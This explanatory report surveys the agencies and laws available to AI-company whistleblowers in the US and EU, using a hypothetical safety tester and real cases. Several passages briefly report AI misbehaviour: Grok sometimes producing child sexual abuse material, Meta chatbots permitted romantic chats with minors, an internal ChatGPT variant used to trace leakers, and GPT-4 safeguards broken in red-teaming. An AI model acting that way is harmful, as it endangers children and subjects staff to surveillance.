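# Government contact points for AI whistleblowers, and why employees are unsure which agency to approach

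## What is a government contact point for whistleblowers, and what must it do?

A government contact point for whistleblowers is an office or official that a government has publicly named to receive reports of a certain kind of wrongdoing or danger at work. In the United States, an aircraft factory worker can report a suspected safety violation through a form on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website, and a nuclear plant worker can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In most places, employees of AI companies have no such obvious choice. Several agencies might be interested in what they know, but none is clearly the right one to tell.

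Definitions of a whistleblower vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* describes whistleblowers as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. A widely used 1985 definition by the researchers Near and Miceli, quoted in *The Sound of Silence* by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" and requires that they be reported to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". Under that definition, complaining to a colleague who cannot act on the problem does not count. A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to someone able to act on it. Potential whistleblowers therefore need to know who that is.

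A disclosure is the information a whistleblower passes on, and the recipient is the person or body that receives it. Disclosures can be formal or informal, as in the U.S. Code's rules for federal employees. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it, for example by dismissing or demoting the employee or taking away equity. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its subject, its recipient and what the employee believed, so the same memo can be protected when sent to one recipient but not another.

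In a hypothetical case, Ruth runs safety tests at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models (several laws draw the line by the computing power used). The company has its offices in California and also sells its models in Europe. Ruth has two concerns. First, the company publicly reported that its current model gave no useful help with planning cyberattacks in safety tests, but Ruth has the logs of tests in which it did. Second, an unreleased model did far worse on the same tests, and she thinks outsiders would get round its safeguards within a day. The company has not lied about this second model, and Ruth can find no law that the company is breaking with it.

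### What happens to a disclosure after it arrives

Suppose Ruth writes to an office. Two laws set out in unusual detail what should happen next. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers people in public and private work who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Congress wrote section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code for federal employees. Ruth works for a private company and could not count on the American procedure, but it shows the stages clearly because it assigns them to different people.

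A contact point must first receive the disclosure, record it and acknowledge it. Under the directive, an authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks it not to or the acknowledgement might reveal their identity. It must accept reports in writing and by voice, and in a face-to-face meeting if the whistleblower wants one. If a report reaches the wrong member of staff, that person must forward it unaltered and keep the whistleblower's name secret. Authorities must also publish their postal and electronic addresses and phone numbers in an easily found section of their websites, and state there whether they record calls. Publishing these details makes an office a contact point, because even an agency with all the powers it needs can receive no reports if people outside it don't know where to send them.

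The contact point must then triage the disclosures, sorting them by credibility, urgency and subject. In the American procedure, the Special Counsel, who heads an agency that takes disclosures from federal staff, does this. The Special Counsel has 45 days (15 until Congress changed the figure in 2017) to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals a violation of law, serious mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The directive is looser, letting member states allow their authorities to close clearly minor or repetitive cases if they give reasons, and to deal with serious breaches first when many reports come in.

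Referral means passing the disclosure to a body that has the power to deal with it. If a disclosure passes the test, the Special Counsel sends it to the head of the agency concerned rather than investigating its substance. The agency head must investigate and report back in writing within 60 days, or longer if the Special Counsel agrees. The weakness of this process is that the agency investigates itself. As a check, the Special Counsel reviews whether the findings look reasonable and sends the report, with any comments from the whistleblower, to the President and the responsible committees of Congress. If no report arrives in time, the Special Counsel tells the President and the committees that it is missing.

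A European authority that receives a report outside its competence must send it securely to the right authority and tell the whistleblower that it has done so. A wrong guess therefore delays the disclosure but does not end it. The American statute has a weaker rule: if the Special Counsel decides not to pass on a federal employee's disclosure, it must give the employee its reasons and the names of other offices that take disclosures.

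An investigation can end in prosecution, a demand for repayment or no action. The directive counts closing the file as follow-up, which is fair because some reports are mistaken. The whistleblower should get feedback in every case. European authorities have three months, or six in justified cases, to explain what they have done or plan to do, and why. American federal employees receive a copy of the agency's report and have 15 days to comment on it. However, they don't get the report if the investigation finds evidence of a crime and the agency refers it to the Attorney General, so whistleblowers who expose crimes may learn less about the outcome than those who expose lesser misconduct.

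### Four questions in one

To decide whom to tell, Ruth needs to know which body may lawfully receive her disclosure, which can understand it, which has the power to act on it, and which will protect her afterwards. These may be different bodies.

The lawful recipients of a whistleblower's report vary by statute, in ways nobody could guess from the nature of the danger. Among the laws collected by the Congressional Research Service, the money-laundering law protects people who report to the Treasury, the Attorney General, a federal regulator, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The antitrust law protects only reports to the federal government or to people inside the company. A 1980 law on asbestos in schools protects employees who tell the public about the problem.

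Ruth's test logs are also probably trade secrets, which are information with economic value because the company keeps it secret. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the law and AI research group LawAI, explains that federal law makes an employee immune from liability for revealing a trade secret if she does so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That would cover the logs behind the false account if Ruth suspects the falsehood is illegal, but it does not cover the logs on the unreleased model if she suspects only that the model is dangerous.

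An agency can be legally entitled to receive a disclosure without being able to understand it. A lawyer in a state attorney general's office, for example, may be unable to tell a damning test result from a routine one. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good legislation from two organisations that work on AI risk, therefore recommends that any agency receiving AI disclosures have technical experts on its staff or within easy reach. It puts equal weight on having an agency with the power to act.

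That power usually comes from a rule or a licence. The NRC (2017) invites workers and the public to report any "potential or actual" safety issue within its jurisdiction, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. It can accept such a wide range of concerns because it licenses the plants. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so an agency that received Ruth's warning about the unreleased model might believe her but be unable to order the company to do anything. In the preamble to its directive, the European Union (2019) accepts two kinds of recipient: an authority that can investigate and remedy the breach itself, or one that can refer the report and make sure someone else does.

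Yet another agency often handles protection from retaliation. A nuclear worker who loses a job after raising a safety concern can complain to the NRC, to the Department of Labor or to both. According to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC can only take enforcement action against the employer. Personal remedies for the worker come from the Department of Labor.

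### Disclosures, incident reports and retaliation complaints

A complaint about losing one's job differs from a disclosure, but people easily confuse the two because agencies use the word "whistleblower" for both. The difference matters because the two can go to different agencies. Under the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*, named after an aviation industry law, the FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, rules on the alleged retaliation.

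The FAA keeps the employee's name from the company, and its inspectors do not reveal that a whistleblower prompted their visit, according to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*. These reports are confidential, meaning that the recipient knows who is reporting but keeps it secret. The program does not accept anonymous reports, in which even the recipient does not know, though a separate FAA hotline does. OSHA, by contrast, must disclose the employee's name and allegations to the company, because it cannot investigate a dismissal without naming the person dismissed. The employee has 90 days from learning of the retaliation to file with OSHA. Someone who sent a safety warning to the FAA and assumed that this also started a retaliation case could miss the deadline.

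An incident report differs from both because it comes from the company, which is required by law to report a harmful or dangerous event. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An office that takes these reports is not necessarily the right one for an employee to approach. Nor can a company's report replace the employee's disclosure, because management decides how to describe the event and may leave out what the employee would have included. In Ruth's case there may be no event to report, since the false account is a document on a website and the unreleased model has not yet harmed anyone.

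### Why AI makes the choice harder

People outside an AI company can see very little of what Ruth sees. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped create it. This makes her disclosure valuable but hard for a recipient to check. Ganz and Koch report that in other industries, whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits only 16.5%. This is good evidence that insiders notice problems, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because fraud is illegal and governments already have offices that pursue it. A group of AI employees pointed out in a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn" that many of the dangers they fear involve no lawbreaking.

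Most American whistleblower law for private companies protects reports of legal violations. There is no general federal statute, so protection comes from federal laws for particular industries and subjects, together with state law. The laws that OSHA enforces generally protect employees who report conduct they reasonably believe violates a relevant federal law, although some go further. The main California statute, which covers most employees of the leading American AI companies, protects reports of violations of any federal, state or local law, but it is still limited to violations.

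Bullock and Arnold consider a case that combines both of Ruth's concerns. A company's own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider flimsy, otherwise ignores the danger, and misstates the test results in public. They think a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. They compare the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999 when no one was sure it was lawful. By the time the courts had ruled on it, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2005.

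The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, is more hopeful. AIWI's *Contact Hub* warns employees not to assume that they are unprotected because there is no AI-specific law, and says that securities law may cover large gaps between a company's public statements and its internal reality. The two views differ less than they seem to, because under many statutes the test is whether the employee reasonably believed that the employer was breaking the law, and a belief can be reasonable while the legal question is still open. Ruth can probably meet that standard for the false account, once a lawyer has helped her name the law in question, but she can't meet it for the unreleased model because she has no suspected violation to report.

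Some laws protect a broader range of reports. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without pointing to a broken law, LawAI notes, and Illinois has a similar rule for all employees in the state. SB 53 now protects such reports for some AI dangers of catastrophic scale, and a bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. The European Union's directive goes part of the way, since it counts formally lawful conduct as a "breach", but only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule.

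LawAI points out that a law protecting all disclosures about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers, and that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. It proposes protecting reports of danger as well as reports of violations. If trade secrets are a concern, it would limit that protection to employees who report to a designated government office or hotline that can keep the information secure. Under that limit, Ruth could not safely report the unreleased model until such an office or hotline existed.

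## Where have AI insiders taken their concerns, and what do they say about the choice?

People inside real AI companies describe much the same difficulty as the fictional Ruth. The most direct evidence is AIWI's 2025 survey of employees at frontier developers. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave the main results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. All the respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern or act on it. Koch paraphrased one as saying they wouldn't try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated reporting channel.

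Koch did not say how many people answered, so "all the respondents" could mean ten people or two hundred. AIWI sent out a separate link for each company, partly through its own network and partly to employees directly, and then added a public call for answers. It collected no names or contact details, which was sensible because few people would want to confirm their work email address for a survey about whistleblowing, but this makes the answers hard to check. Because the survey spread partly through the contacts of a whistleblower support group, it probably also overrepresents people who were already worried. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about AI employees in general, though the answers show that not knowing whom to contact would stop at least some of them from reporting a concern.

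AIWI also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for dedicated government channels. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) welcomes a European channel that AIWI advised on, and quotes two survey respondents in support of the idea. One of them wanted a place for employees to take information and assurance that sharing it was "both authorized and appropriate".

### Doubts that begin inside the company

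About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. One worried about turning a minor issue into a major crisis. A senior safety team member told AIWI that this doubt was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower, though Koch warned that the difference might come from a small sample. People in this position want someone to consult before they report anything, so an office that accepted only finished allegations would be of little use to them.

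Many also knew little about their own employers' reporting systems. According to Koch, 55% of respondents did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy or where to find it, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors. *AI Companies*, a page from AIWI's campaign to make the companies publish their policies, reports that "a large share" did not know or understand the internal systems, but it gives quotations rather than figures. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when an employee took the whistleblowing training.

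These internal systems matter to governments because most people try them first. About three-quarters of those who won rewards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had done so. An employee who doesn't know the company's own policy is unlikely to have compared the powers of federal agencies. AIWI says insiders often tell it they can "only go to a journalist or a lawyer", including some who are already filing a disclosure.

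Even finding the right lawyer can depend on luck. Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. A friend happened to know a lawyer who knew whistleblowing law. The employee had also happened to use the word "fraud" in internal emails, which helped bring the case under legal protection. Google failed to get the case dismissed and later settled.

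A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, may provide better figures. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and about disclosure channels. AIWI says it filters out impostors by tracking how people reach the survey and asking small questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be out yet.

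### One tester's search for someone to tell

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had to decide where to take his concerns in late 2022. He was on the "red team" for OpenAI's GPT-4, a group of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version it expected to refuse harmful requests, but Labenz found its safeguards trivially easy to break. His contacts at the company would not tell him whether the model had to meet any safety standard before launch. He did not think GPT-4 itself was very dangerous, but he saw capabilities improving much faster than safeguards.

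Labenz says he did not think of going to a regulator at first and wouldn't have done it anyway, because he didn't know "who would you go to" and doubted that they would have any sense of what was going on. He thought about the press, but did not know which journalist to trust and feared that publicity would draw even more investment into AI. He asked friends who worked on AI safety, and one suggested OpenAI's board, since a non-profit controlled the company. Labenz told his contacts what he was going to do and spoke to a board member, who said they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders.

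A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, with better controls than Labenz had seen. He concluded that the company had been better prepared than its silence suggested. Part of his alarm was mistaken, and a recipient with technical knowledge and the standing to question OpenAI might have quickly discovered this. Labenz supports and has donated to AIWI, and he tells the story partly to recommend its advice service. His is still the fullest account of how someone ruled out the government without contacting it.

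### From an online comment to the SEC

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and left in 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he announced his departure in April on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. In a comment there in May, he revealed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He had expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention".

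Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, which had forbidden people to mention that they existed. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the clauses from its standard exit papers and to release most former employees from them. An agency would have struggled to act that fast. But Kokotajlo had exposed the terms of a contract, which any reader could understand. He had said little about the dangers of OpenAI's technology, and a confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined the company still limited what he could say.

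In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. They also asked the companies to create an anonymous process for employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but they did not specify which regulators.

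A public letter was a reasonable choice for people who wanted companies to change their policies, since they had no particular violation for an agency to investigate. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, which had opened about two months earlier, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. Google did not comment. One signatory, William Saunders, also testified to the Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced systems safe.

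In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, the federal agency that oversees financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally prevented employees from warning regulators about serious risks. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers. The complaint fitted the SEC's remit because the agency has rules against agreements that stop people reporting to it. The choice of agency would have been much less clear if the whistleblowers had wanted to report a dangerous model.

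Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC took any action. Members of Congress responded more visibly. Five senators wrote to Altman that month to ask about the agreements and the company's safety commitments. Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own questions in August, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The SEC may have done a good deal in private, but an employee deciding where to report a concern would have only the public record to judge by.

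### An engineer's report to the Federal Trade Commission

In 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board. He also went to the Senate. He had found that the tool could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and had raised the problem inside Microsoft and called for warnings and restrictions. His reasons for choosing the FTC are not on record, but a consumer protection agency is a natural place to report a product that anyone can use.

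Accounts of the result differ. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, report an allegation that Microsoft kept marketing the product without significant changes. AIWI says that Microsoft never withdrew the product but has since updated some safety features, and it credits Jones's public escalation for the updates. AIWI's summary mentions no FTC action. Jones still worked at Microsoft when AIWI published his story in 2026.

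### The resignations of autumn 2026

Two departing employees took their concerns straight to the public in the autumn of 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could wipe out humanity and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

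Both men were judging how whole companies behave, which concerns voters and legislators at least as much as investigators. Their choice of audience is therefore weak evidence about whether they knew of an official channel.

### What the case collection can and cannot show

AIWI's *ai and tech whistleblowers stories*, last updated in March 2026, started from more than 70 such cases and covers 22 so far. Six involve people who gave their names, and 16 are anonymous. Of the six named cases, four began with an internal report and five reached regulators or legislators at some point.

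Named whistleblowers, then, do seem to reach officials, but three of the six cases have little to do with frontier AI. Frances Haugen disclosed documents about the harms of Facebook, Jack Poulson left Google over a censored search engine for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. Krupski's reports to American regulators, who were already responsible for dealing with unsafe cars, contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, according to AIWI.

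Of the 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected for *Anonymous Sources*, from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety, and most of them became public mainly through the press. Eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told *Business Insider* that users had requested child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than reporting by named people.

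Journalists can also bring a concern to officials whom the employee never contacted. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters' source was an anonymous employee. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation, the FTC began an inquiry, and Meta revised the document.

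These cases are poor evidence of where insiders prefer to go, because AIWI built the collection from public sources, such as news articles and congressional records. If an employee reports quietly to the SEC and the agency keeps the name secret, the case will probably never appear. So the collection would be full of reports to the press even if most insiders went to the government.

The count of 16 is also generous. In three cases the sources were, or included, federal employees or officials. Another case concerns OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit critics, whose leaders spoke under their own names. One is about slow data centre construction rather than safety. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Some of the consequences it lists may also have had other causes. For example, French police searched xAI's offices days after a *Washington Post* article about Grok, but they may already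 have been planning the search.

### Why go to a journalist?

One possible reason is that employees do not know where else to go, and some did tell AIWI that they had only journalists and lawyers to turn to. But in the experience of the journalist at Transformer, whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and almost all of them then try an official whistleblowing channel and fail before they approach the media or legislators. These people had found an official channel and lost faith in it. Most of them probably came from outside AI, and the channels may often have been their employers' own, so this does not prove that AI employees have given up on government offices. It does suggest that publishing a government contact address would not be enough for everyone.

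Fear could push an employee toward either a newspaper or a government agency. A newspaper can publish a story without revealing its source, but the employer will then know that someone has talked. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and fed it news articles to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. The report relies on a single anonymous source. An employee who believed it might well prefer an agency, if they trusted it to keep the whole disclosure confidential.

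Some people may want the attention. Labenz admits that he caught himself imagining appearing in *The New Yorker* or on television, and that he had to fight the idea of becoming a hero. Kokotajlo's remark about the media suggests that he didn't want attention, yet he became far more famous. The signatories of the open letter used publicity to put pressure on companies, which even a good private office could not have replaced.

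These explanations call for different remedies. A government can easily fix ignorance by naming an office and telling employees about it, but overcoming distrust takes longer because the office has to show that it understands reports and acts on them. AIWI's survey cannot separate the two explanations, because respondents who had never contacted an agency could doubt that agencies were competent and also not know which one to contact.

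A 2024 report on AI risks, commissioned by the State Department, gives a rough indication of what insiders do when they don't have to search for someone to tell. Gladstone AI, the company that produced it, spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the worries of researchers at these companies. Some employees described lax safety practices or weak security, and the report named neither them nor their employers. According to Harris, many believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. They were willing to talk privately to people working for the government, even though Gladstone could only record their concerns and could not make a company respond.

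## Which US federal agencies could an AI employee approach, and what can each do?

An employee willing to talk to the government in private still has to choose which agency to approach, and no federal agency is in charge of frontier AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (November 2026) describes an "absence of clear, safe pathways" for reporting concerns to the federal government. Many agencies and offices could receive a report, but most of the agencies that can punish an AI company have no special knowledge of its models, and the offices that test models cannot order a company to do anything.

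### Misled investors: the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC polices what companies tell investors. Ruth's false account of the cyberattack tests falls within the agency's authority if investors relied on it when they put money into the company. Since February 2025 the SEC has had a unit that looks for fraud involving AI and other new technologies, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies.

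Employees of privately held companies may wonder whether the SEC's whistleblower programme covers them, and the guides differ. *Whistleblower Protections*, from the AI policy advocacy group Encode, describes the programme as protecting reports of false statements in "public company filings". *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says the programme can also cover private companies that have filed a Form D, the notice a company sends the SEC when it raises money without a full public offering. The law firm's guide is more accurate here, because the ban on securities fraud applies to private sales too. An employee who read only Encode's guide could wrongly rule out the SEC.

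The SEC also has the most developed process for receiving tips. Ruth can remain anonymous if a lawyer submits her tip and deals with the agency's staff for her, though she would have to give the SEC her name to collect a reward. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by using a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint about the company's agreements.

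The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, bans retaliation against people who report to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that this ban covers only people who reported to the SEC itself before the retaliation. An employee who complained to her manager, lost her job the next day and wrote to the SEC the day after would not be covered. Another law covers some internal complaints at publicly traded companies.

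SEC staff wouldn't need expertise in cyberattacks to recognize the false account, because the result the company published differs from the one in its logs. An investigator would have to confirm that the logs are genuine and that the difference would matter to an investor, but both are ordinary questions in a fraud case.

The unreleased model is harder to bring within the SEC's remit. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto lists failure to tell investors about major risks among the violations that AI employees can report, so Ruth might have a case if the company kept quiet about the results while raising money. The firm also lists "underlying safety concerns", but that stretches the SEC's remit a long way, and the firm makes its money from whistleblower cases. At best the SEC could penalise the company for misleading investors, but it could not keep the model off the market.

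It is also unclear how willing the SEC is to pursue such cases now. As of March 2026, Debevoise counted a single AI-related fraud case under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, and found that the SEC was putting less effort into enforcing Rule 21F-17. The time limit for securities fraud cases will outlast this administration, so a tip that gets no response now could still lead to a case under the next one. A later case could address a past lie, but it would be little help with a model due for release in a month.

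### Crimes and cheated customers: the Justice Department and the FTC

The Justice Department can prosecute, and it has several whistleblower programmes. The Criminal Division, the Antitrust Division and the federal prosecutors' office for Manhattan used different statutory tools for theirs instead of following one coordinated directive (Gershel, *Whistleblower Programs*, 2026).

The Criminal Division's Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program, which began in August 2024, is the most likely of these to interest an AI employee. It pays whistleblowers a share of the assets that wrongdoers forfeit. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Pilot Whistleblower Rewards Program And Increased AI Enforcement*, Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, had presented it as a way to fill the gaps between older programmes, which she called a "patchwork quilt" that "doesn't cover the whole bed".

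The Justice Department has expanded its whistleblower rewards pilot, but the program still doesn't cover AI danger. It originally covered abuse of the financial system, foreign corruption outside the SEC's jurisdiction, domestic bribery and private healthcare fraud (Quinn and Primelo, *Whistleblowers Welcomed*, 2026). In May 2025 the department added company crimes involving cartels, immigration, terrorism, sanctions, customs and government procurement (NAVEX, *Analyzing The U.S. Department Of Justice's New Whistleblower Rewards Programs*, 2025).

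Ruth is most likely to get help if her complaint involves a federal contract. If her company won one partly because of its false test results, she could report a fraud on the government. She could also consider the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over such a fraud on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. Neither option would help her much if the company has no federal customers.

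The pilot has become easier to use. In March 2026, the Justice Department gave notice of an online form for tips, according to PolicyRisk's *Snitch Online* (2026). In July, it loosened a rule that had excluded people who could claim a reward through another program, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants* (2026). That change should help employees who aren't sure which agency to approach, since they are less likely to lose a reward by choosing the wrong one.

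A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can expect to escape prosecution if it meets the other conditions, even if the whistleblower wrote to the department first. The whistleblower gets no award for telling prosecutors what they already know. Debevoise, which writes for companies, warns that this encourages employees to go to the government without telling their employer. If Ruth does raise the matter internally first, she has a reason not to wait long before going to the department.

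On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division issued a directive telling its leaders to design incentives for whistleblowers, including people who took part in the crime, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. The information has to be about fraud, so the directive does not create a general channel for AI concerns, though an AI employee could easily mistake it for one. The division's priorities are healthcare, government contracts and other public functions, evasion of federal revenue, and import schemes. Prosecutors must give great weight to "threats to safety or security" when deciding whether to bring charges, but they cannot charge a company over a threat that involves no crime.

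*Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the department's most recent step, on 3 December, was to issue guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. The guidance does not give employees a new place to report concerns, but it may give AI companies a reason to take internal warnings seriously, because a prosecutor could later ask what the company did about them.

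If the company deceived its customers, the FTC is the more natural choice. The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and a false safety result could deceive people and businesses who choose a model because of it. Shane Jones took his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the FTC in 2024, though there is no public sign that the agency acted on them.

The ban on unfair practices might in theory also cover a dangerous model, because it applies to conduct likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid. But the ban would have little to apply to until the company releases the model.

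In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies could break the law by designing chatbots around "ideological objectives" or to avoid discriminatory answers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). So the agency thinks its powers extend to how a chatbot behaves, but its recent statements about AI haven't concerned cyberattack tests. The FTC also has no counterpart to the SEC's whistleblower programme. If the company retaliated, Ruth would probably have to rely on California's general statute.

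### OSHA and the employee's job

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deals with hazards at work under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Its name is misleading because someone with any kind of safety concern might well think of it. An electrician who sees dangerous wiring in a data centre can report it to OSHA, but OSHA has no authority over Ruth's unreleased model, which is a danger to people outside her workplace.

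An employee who faces retaliation after reporting could file a complaint with OSHA. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI, so the complaint would have to fall under a law written for something else, such as securities fraud.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests how hard it can be to prove retaliation. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that the firing was retaliation. They are campaigning for a new law, but their claim is reasonable, because an employer can nearly always offer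 another reason and outsiders rarely have the evidence to test it.

Employees can also sue without involving any federal agency. Debevoise names California and New York laws that let people bring claims if they lose their jobs after warning about weak AI safeguards. This may be the more realistic option for someone at a Californian company, at least for a concern like the false account.

### The offices that can read the test results

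The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious place to look for someone who would understand Ruth's logs. This small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. The department created it out of the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described it as the "primary point of contact for industry in the government".

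Industry here means companies. The other duties in FedScoop's account are writing guidance and voluntary standards, evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, and they don't include taking disclosures from individual employees. CAISI's staff might still read an email from Ruth, but she could not tell from these duties whether they would keep her name secret. CAISI also relies on the goodwill of AI companies for access to models, which puts it in an awkward position if an employee asks it to treat one of those companies as a suspect.

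CAISI got a new director in April 2026, but he was gone within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By November the office still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

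It also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center for informal reports. Some critics fear that this could lead the government to soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes, while others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more money and prominence. An employee considering sending it confidential test results would want to know who else would see them.

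The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, may be even better placed to judge Ruth's evidence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, called for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

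Ruth has the kind of results that these tests are meant to produce, but the arrangement is between the government and the developer. If her company doesn't offer its model, the order gives the NSA no power to demand it, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. The order mentions insiders only in its conditions for government access, which include guarding against "insider-risk". It has no procedure for an employee who thinks her company is withholding a model.

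The same order required a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. The White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. According to Lau and colleagues, Gold Eagle helps agencies, AI companies and the operators of essential services find and fix these flaws.

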